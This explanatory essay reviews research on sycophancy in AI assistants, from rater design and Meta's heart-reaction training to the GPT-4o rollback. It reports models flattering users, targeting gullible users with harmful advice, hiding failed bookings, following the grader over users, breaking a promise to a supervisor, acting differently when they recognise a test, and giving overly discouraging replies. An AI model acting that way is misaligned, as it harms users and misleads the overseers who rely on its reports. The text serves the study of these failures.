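Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, as a diner judges the meal he ordered. They reason that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs. Someone who states a mistaken belief in a request usually holds it, so they are more likely than an independent rater to favour an answer that agrees with it.

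Who rates the answers could change what the reward model learns. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in five holds a certain false belief about a medicine. Given one answer that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it, believers choose the agreeing answer 80 per cent of the time and everyone else chooses it 30 per cent of the time. The agreeing answer wins 80 per cent of comparisons if believers rate the answers to their own questions, but only 40 per cent if randomly chosen people rate them. With the randomly chosen raters, the reward model learns to favour the answer that corrects the belief.

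Independent raters protect much better against one user's odd theory than against a common myth. If four people in five believed the myth, the answer agreeing with it would win 70 per cent of comparisons among randomly chosen raters. Using independent raters also does nothing about those who choose a supportive answer out of kindness, even though they know the user is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and the three datasets offer only weak evidence about it. Chatbot Arena users rate answers to their own questions, and the large margin there on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But the overall margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, even though its crowdworkers were only playing the part of a user and may not have believed what the request said.

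Community Alignment had the smallest margin, but its raters were not fully independent either. Its annotators judged answers both to prepared prompts and to prompts of their own, and they wrote every message after the first turn of a conversation. It also differs from Chatbot Arena in several other ways that could explain the gap:

- The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour and had training and attention checks, while Chatbot Arena's voters were ordinary users of an open website.
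- The researchers deliberately generated answers that reflected different values, which may have led annotators to choose on grounds other than agreement.
- Users' beliefs about themselves came up in 37 per cent of the Community Alignment examples and about 10 per cent of those from Chatbot Arena.
- Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement.

Language is a less likely explanation. About two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are not in English, but the margin for the English comparisons was only 0.7 points.

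Researchers could test this directly by asking people to write requests about things they believe, then having each writer and a stranger rate the same answers. Comparing Community Alignment's prepared prompts with the annotators' own would be an easier start, although the two sets probably cover different subjects.

### What people notice as sycophantic

In these studies people chose the answers, but an AI model decided which answers were agreeable. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* makes a similar criticism of the wider field. It reviews common methods, such as telling a model about the user's background or asking it "Are you sure?", and finds that none of the studies measured how people perceive the resulting behaviour. One study employed crowdworkers, but asked them about the model's overall performance. The review recommends a term such as "agreeableness bias" when researchers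 have not measured people's perceptions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their grader with human judgments, but the three people who labelled the main test set had co-written the study. The grader flagged every answer that most of them considered inappropriately agreeable. It also flagged 24 answers that most of them considered acceptable, so it probably overstates how common the fault is.

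The criticism is weaker where the facts are clear. An answer that endorses a false claim is sycophantic whether or not the user notices, and a user who has been successfully flattered is a poor judge of whether the answer was sycophantic. People's perceptions matter more when the user wants comfort or encouragement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes that whether this kind of validation is wrong depends on the context, and that some researchers judge it against human behaviour.

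Raters who notice flattery may mark it down, which would also affect the reward. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9 per cent of them. Some users felt that ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position, while others valued the validation as emotional support. People who discuss the problem online have already noticed it, so the study can't show how many users miss it.

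Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had users rate their own conversations, much as diners judge their own meals. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. Another 198 people received feedback on emails they had written. Of the four versions, one had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy first, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable.

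Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate either of the agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Users therefore seem to penalise disagreement without rewarding extra flattery, much as exaggerated agreement did not earn servers significantly higher tips. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 82 per cent for the accuracy-first version, 60 per cent for the ordinary one and 9 per cent for the strongly agreeable one.

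With about 50 people per version in each study, the experiment could easily have missed a small reward for extra flattery. The ordinary version was already fairly agreeable, siding with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one test. The low ratings for the accuracy-first version don't show that people prefer falsehoods, because the policy questions had no correct answer and participants may have found its criticism cold.

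## Experiments that train models on approval

Raters' choices show which answers earn approval, but not what a model learns from being rewarded for them. To find that out, researchers have to train a model on a chosen reward and compare its behaviour before and after. They have done this with simulated users, real users of a commercial chatbot, AI judges and automated graders.

### Training on simulated users

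*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that closely resembles tipping, because the user who receives an answer also rates it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on both. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

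The table gives average ratings for four kinds of conversation, before and after training with simulated users who could all be won over by the wrong behaviour.

| Conversation | What tended to earn a high rating | What the model learned to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage it | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Say the booking had gone through | 2.9 | 8.3 |
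| Advice | The user trying something risky and enjoying it | Leave out the risks | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | Agreement with the user | Agree with any view, however extreme | 6.8 | 9.6 |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had stopped using heroin was tempted to take some before a food critic's visit, and the trained model told him it was a great idea. In the booking conversations, the user couldn't see the tool's error message and gave a rating before he could find out that he had no table. The diners who tipped a waitress for forecasting good weather also did so before they could find out whether she was right.

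The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because their method reinforces only replies that the model produces, and a safety-trained model rarely recommends heroin. Small differences among acceptable replies were apparently enough to start the shift toward harmful ones. Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Some of the harmful behaviour spread to other tasks. For example, a model trained only on the advice conversations also lied about bookings.

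The researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward these things, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit a weakness in the reward, even after earlier safety training, but not how many real people would reward the same things. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the set-up was unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices always turned out well.

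### Singling out the users who reward flattery

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction presumably don't want it to recommend a relapse. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the model approved of what they were tempted to do. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll explains that the rest preferred replies that were compassionate but set boundaries.

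Nobody told the model which group a user belonged to, but each conversation began with a note giving the user's age, job, history and character traits, like the memory that some chatbots keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers showed this with two versions of an invented restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model suggested exploring the causes of his stress when the note described him as willing to do so, but told him to shout more often when the note described him as believing that the chatbot's advice was infallible.

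The targeting continued even at the smallest share of gameable users the study tested. The researchers' post about the work, *Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing*, reports that the harm to these users hardly changed with how common they were. It suggests that the number of examples matters more than the proportion. If gameable users accounted for 2 per cent of a service's million rated conversations, there would be 20,000 such examples.

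Average ratings would give a developer little warning that a model is harming some users. After training with 2 per cent gameable users, the model's average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5 among gameable users and from 6.8 to 7.1 among the rest. The average across all users rose by about 0.4 points, and only about a ninth of that rise came from the gameable users, whom the model was harming. By contrast, a model trained entirely on gameable users averaged 1.4 with the others, so a developer who released it would soon hear complaints.

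The word "gullible" may seem too obvious a clue, so the researchers tried subtler ones, making half the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use favourite colour even faster than it had learned to use gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" made it more careful. The two hardest versions had no note, and the users' first messages differed subtly in one and were identical in the other. When the model could learn more from the user's second message, its replies were harmful in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others, who would not have rewarded the harm.

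The waiters whom Sisk and Gallick interviewed also sorted their customers by expected reward, and gave big tippers better service. Big tippers benefit from this, whereas gameable users get worse advice from the model than everyone else. A closer parallel would be a waiter who knows which regular is trying to stop drinking, and refills that customer's glass because it earns a good tip.

Favouring a big tipper also takes a waiter's time away from other tables, where people may notice and complain. The model, by contrast, could treat gameable users differently without giving the other 98 per cent worse service.

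Paid raters are harder to target in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, but it can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training can teach a model to convince human evaluators that its wrong answers are right. Williams and colleagues regard that study as support for their own because it used real people, though with less at stake.

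### Why the safeguards failed

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data.

A standard test from Sharma and colleagues measures how far a user's suggestion changes a model's answers to factual questions. On a combined measure where higher is worse, the original model scored 0.14 and the model that targeted 2 per cent of therapy users scored 0.13. A therapy model trained with added safety data looked safer, scoring 0.06, but it still encouraged harmful wishes. The test questions resemble neither the therapy conversations nor the notes about gameable users, so they are unlikely to trigger the harmful behaviour.

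The second safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove highly rated conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly. The researchers tried filters based on a general instruction, a written constitution and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced the harm, but none worked reliably.

In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline replies that remained. If slightly more indulgent replies consistently get better ratings than slightly firmer ones, the model can keep becoming more indulgent without training on any example that a judge would reject.

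In the booking conversations, the filter missed subtler manipulation. The researchers had told the filter explicitly that hiding errors from the user was deceptive, and the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it began to talk people out of booking. When the tool failed for a user who wanted a pass to a film festival, the model warned that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, so the user might never discover that anything had gone wrong.

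Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole. A restaurant owner who forbids free wine but lets diners set the waiter's pay has a similar problem, because the waiter still gains from finding favours the rule doesn't cover.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers asked trained models to write out their thinking before answering, the models occasionally wrote an explicit plan to exploit the user. Much more often, they argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, the researchers wrote in the prompt that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong.

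Experiments with simulated users don't measure how often real people would reward such behaviour, or how they would respond to its consequences. A person who arrives at a restaurant and finds no reservation may stop using the chatbot, but the simulation ended after one or two exchanges. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and produced no significant further increase in harm. The models were also small by current standards. A larger model might recognise harmful requests more reliably or identify gameable users from subtler clues, and these experiments don't establish which effect would be stronger.

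### What users' hearts taught Meta's chatbot

Meta has tested training on approval with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured approval by the "love" reaction, a heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

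Researchers trained a reward model to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned each user to one of the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

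| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is much less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

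The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also began saying goodbye at odd moments. The version with the largest weight sometimes said "Bye!" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. In another example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

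People often give a heart when a pleasant conversation is ending, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received one. The reward model learned this association, and training then produced more farewells.

The farewells can't account for much of the increase in hearts. Even if saying "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, raising the frequency of "bye" from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would increase total hearts by only about 2 per cent. The warmer tone more likely explains most of the gain. Similarly, servers who write "Thank You" on the bill earn more in tips without any change to the meal.

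Han and colleagues did not measure how often the model agreed with false beliefs, so the study is evidence about pleasing users rather than about sycophancy in the strict sense. Some of the results are still concerning. The reward model distinguished poorly between factual and false replies, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts, even though training included a separate reward for safety.

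The experiment shows that a small weight on real users' approval can change a large model's behaviour, which the simulations could not establish. The changes were far milder than those in Williams and colleagues' study. Most of the reward for Meta's model still came from helpfulness and safety, and users mostly give hearts for a friendly tone, whereas some of the simulated users rewarded support for drug use.

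### Training with an AI judge

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge's written criteria can make a model more sycophantic. They trained the language model Llama 3.2 3B on scores from judges with different criteria.

The researchers began with a catalogue of 3,602 values found in real conversations with AI, such as supportiveness and empathy. They picked 20 because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote criteria for each value. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. Each value also had a second set of criteria that rewarded its opposite.

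After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the 20 values agreed inappropriately on 39.88 per cent of test prompts. Models trained on the opposite criteria did so on 36.93 per cent, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points.

The effect is small. A model trained with a neutral judge already agreed inappropriately on 37.89 per cent of prompts, and emphasising the values added only about 2 points. The remaining point of the difference came from the opposite criteria, which made the models less agreeable than the neutral one.

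The gap was still growing when training stopped. It was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. This fits Shapira and colleagues' account of how optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward, although it doesn't show how large the gap would have become with more training.

The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Well-meant criteria can therefore teach a model to agree too much, but 2.95 points is not an estimate of the effect of a developer's ordinary criteria. The study also used only one small model and one training method, and larger models might respond differently.

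### When the grader and the user want different things

A model that has learned to satisfy a grader other than the user may disappoint the user. Similarly, a waiter paid according to a mystery shopper's checklist might offer dessert to every customer, even those in a hurry to leave.

When the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that serves the user and a model that serves the grader behave the same way and earn the same reward. Training therefore can't favour one over the other, and a developer can't tell them apart by watching their behaviour. They behave differently only when the user and the grader want different things.

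In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI created such conflicts by changing what a model believed. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's automated grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents said the reverse. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy wrote code with the quotation marks that its own documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader rather than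 the user.

The researchers repeated this with two other features of programming style, and with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law in place of the users. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, for instance when users disagreed with OpenAI's leadership, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions sided with the grader simply because they had absorbed the documents better.

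Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. They had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a programming task it could complete only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

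| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed the late version's behaviour, since it had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise 91 per cent of the time. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators, gave similar results.

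This evidence is limited to one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks but mixed on the other two, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked. But when tested on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, it usually identified the right target. It also detected a much stronger pull towards the grader in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during separate training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

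These tests suggest a different path to sycophancy from the one in Williams and colleagues' experiments, where the user was also the grader. A model that follows its grader will flatter a user when it predicts that the grader will reward flattery, whatever the user would prefer. It might stop if it predicted a penalty, and start again where it predicted that nobody was grading. However, none of the tests measured flattery, and they don't settle whether a model wants reward.

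### Changing what earns the reward

One way to improve the reward is to delay the rating. The user whose booking failed gave a good rating because he hadn't yet arrived at the restaurant. *RLHS* (2025) tests a version of this idea called hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome of the model's advice before they judge it. In three simulated tasks with an AI consultant, and in experiments with people, models trained this way gave significantly more useful advice than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied.

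The approach depends on simulating the right consequences, which is harder when advice leads to a long chain of events. Looking only a short way ahead can make things worse. In Williams and colleagues' advice conversations, users gave ratings after acting on the advice. One skipped the medicine that protected his transplanted organ, felt wonderful that day and was pleased with the chatbot. Such ratings trained the model to encourage risks, because the simulation ended before the harm occurred.

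Another approach keeps the immediate rating but subtracts a penalty for agreement, as in Shapira and colleagues' formula. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple detector to recognise signs of sycophancy inside a reward model, and lowered the scores of answers that showed them. Choosing answers by the adjusted score reduced sycophancy in several openly available models.

Williams and colleagues tried something similar, using the conversations their filter rejected as examples of what not to do. In the booking conversations, the model still learned to talk people out of their plans, because the filter screened for lies.

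## Deployed assistants and their users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update had added users' ratings to the training reward, and it flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published a short account of the failure on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes its reply to a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius, and the user said it had recommended investing $30,000.

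### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, based on things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Its developers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one update. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

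OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

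Changes that look safe separately can cause trouble together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.4 points below a frank one, and two changes each add 0.25 points to the flattering answer. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, at *β* = 8, a model that flattered 30 per cent of the time before training would end up flattering 2 per cent of the time with neither change, 11 per cent with one and 49 per cent with both.

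OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update without the ratings, so we can't tell from the episode how much they contributed. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence of cause because it varied only the weight on users' approval. OpenAI's two accounts also leave it unclear how new the ratings were. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account, describes thumbs ratings as part of how the company normally shapes its models, while the longer one describes an additional reward that came with this update.

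Willison at first suspected the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. ChatGPT's included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI later confirmed that this phrase was not the cause.

### Why testing did not stop the release

The update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

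The company trusted the users' response over the experts' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much people use the model. The company was therefore judging the update partly by the same kind of rating that the update had added to the reward, much as a restaurant owner might judge waiters by their tips.

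OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle changes. In the shorter account, OpenAI said the sycophancy came from focusing too much on short-term feedback, and that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to offer a choice of personalities, which could help people who dislike flattery but also let those who enjoy it choose more.

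### Whether people prefer a sycophantic assistant

OpenAI's users seemed to like the update before the company withdrew it. Controlled experiments can test whether people generally prefer a sycophantic assistant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments, with 2,405 people in total, in the United States.

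In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that was set up either to side with them or to disapprove.

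People rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live conversations and one of the imagined dilemmas, they also trusted the sycophantic AI 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it for similar questions.

After the live conversations, participants whose chatbot had sided with them were also 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. Among participants who wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after non-sycophantic replies, compared with 50 per cent after sycophantic ones.

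Neither a warmer tone nor a different stated author changed these effects on judgment. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair".

These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so the results may reflect participants' dislike of criticism more than their enjoyment of flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. Naveed and Fain's experiment did include an ordinary version, and its results suggest that dislike of criticism matters more. In the live conversations, the researchers also heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants may have been right.

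### When extra flattery does not help

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one and with no chatbot. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The more sycophantic chatbot had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

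Participants slightly disliked the extra sycophancy. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference could easily be due to chance. They rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o, a larger difference than the change in sycophancy made.

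The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument when that argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it made people's choices less extreme. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and answers to questions with a correct answer became more accurate. The chatbot apparently gave people enough useful information to outweigh its bias towards their views.

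The more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely to mention a supporting argument. It removed most of this benefit, leaving the gap about where it was without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further towards their initial leanings.

The two studies differ in both the comparison and the subject. People have little pride at stake when deciding how to invest, but they want to be in the right when they describe a quarrel. An assistant may therefore give a user useful financial advice but bad advice about his marriage. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions that involve a person's ego or identity.

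### What a developer could gain from flattery

A chatbot's compliments cost its developer almost nothing, whereas a restaurant owner pays for extra wine. If compliments bring users back, the developer profits from them. In the restaurant illustration, that profit would correspond to a negative *k*, the owner's cost for each unit of pleasing. With *k* at −0.5 and *b* at 0.8, the owner would gain 1.4*t*, compared with *t* from a waiter who only serves. The owner would then have no reason to stop the waiter from flattering diners, even when the flattery harmed them.

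Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little incentive to reduce sycophancy and that market forces alone are unlikely to fix it. They suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for it before release. But they asked people right after one interaction whether they would return, and didn't measure whether people kept using or paying for an assistant. The link Meta found between hearts and continued use doesn't show that flattery caused people to stay either.

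The main counterargument is that developers also depend on long-term trust. OpenAI withdrew an update that test users had liked, and acknowledged that ChatGPT's personality affects how much people trust it. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared their chatbots with 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more arguments for a user's leaning than against it, but none was as sycophantic as the version instructed to be more so. They suggest that developers may already supply roughly as much validation as users want. That may still be more than is good for users.

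Reputation protects users only if enough of them discover that the advice was bad. Suppose flattery raises the share of users who stay each month from 90 to 91 per cent, before counting those who discover this and leave. Flattery then reduces the overall share who stay only if more than about 1.1 per cent make that discovery each month.

Reputation is likely to discourage crude flattery more than plausible agreement. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise the problem within two days of completing the release. But personal advice is often a credence good, meaning that users can't easily judge its quality even after acting on it. For example, someone who stops speaking to his sister because a chatbot took his side may never learn that he was wrong.

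### How a user profile increases agreement

Many assistants receive a profile of the user or a record of earlier conversations along with a new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models, using 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. They sent each message alone and then with various kinds of background information.

| Information before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
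|---|---|
| Profile of the person | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation without a profile | −1.45 |

Without background information, the models agreed inappropriately about 22 per cent of the time on average. A one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased that rate by about a third. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect did not come simply from adding a description of a person.

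Nobody trained the models on these profiles or rewarded them for using the information. Earlier training may have taught them to adapt to users, but the increase required no new reward. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, repeated rewards taught a model which users to indulge. A closer restaurant parallel is a waiter who gets a note about a diner's opinions before going to the table, and who may start agreeing with the diner even if his pay hasn't changed.

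So removing thumbs ratings from training might not remove this source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers could summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement.

Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0 per cent of those from people who seemed open to it. The profile's effect was almost the same whether the stakes were medium or high. The people were invented and the messages were meant to provoke sycophancy, so these figures don't estimate how often sycophancy happens in ordinary use.

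### Whether sycophancy is falling

Measurements from 2026 suggest that leading models have become better at resisting plain factual errors, but don't show that sycophancy has fallen in general. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that leading models now score close to zero on an older test of whether they repeat users' opinions, retract answers under pressure or accept false premises. The researchers instead used a test of whether models protect a user's self-image too much.

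*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that more capable models tended to be less sycophantic, based on the 12 models with available capability scores. The study covered 17 models, and none of the eight closed models had a sycophancy rate above 17.5 per cent. Rates were highest for education, at 39 per cent, and for relationships and the workplace, at 32 per cent. They were lowest for the environment, at 7 per cent.

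In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, but gave "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, slightly more often.

Other results show no steady improvement. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024 across the models they compared.

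The rates also remain high when a user keeps applying pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and adapted to the replies. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophantic behaviour, at 26.2 per cent of scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 64.4 per cent. In 94 per cent of the cases the judge cited, the failure came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

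The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so these rates do not represent everyday use. They wrote two versions of each scenario and usually kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed, which probably makes that model's rate of 42.3 per cent look worse than it should.

They also tried changing the system prompt. One prompt told the models to put accuracy first, and another also asked for appropriate warmth. The table gives the share of scenarios in which two of the models were sycophantic, or failed to respond properly to the user's feelings.

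| Model and failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor response to feelings | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra: poor response to feelings | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy considerably without retraining a model or making it cold. But Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined prompt to do well on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

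Rates from different tests are hard to compare. Gemini models averaged 11 per cent in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate in *FIGS*. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that results can change substantially when a user asks a question instead of asserting something.

Real conversations avoid the problem of artificial prompts. Willison quotes figures Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, two subjects on which users can't easily check advice.

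Improvements on developers' own tests could also overstate improvements in ordinary use, because newer models more often recognise when they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it had recognised a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. These audits covered many kinds of behaviour, and cheema argues that Anthropic has said little about how test awareness changes what the model does. Anthropic had reported only modest effects on behaviour for Sonnet 5.

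## Where tips and training rewards differ

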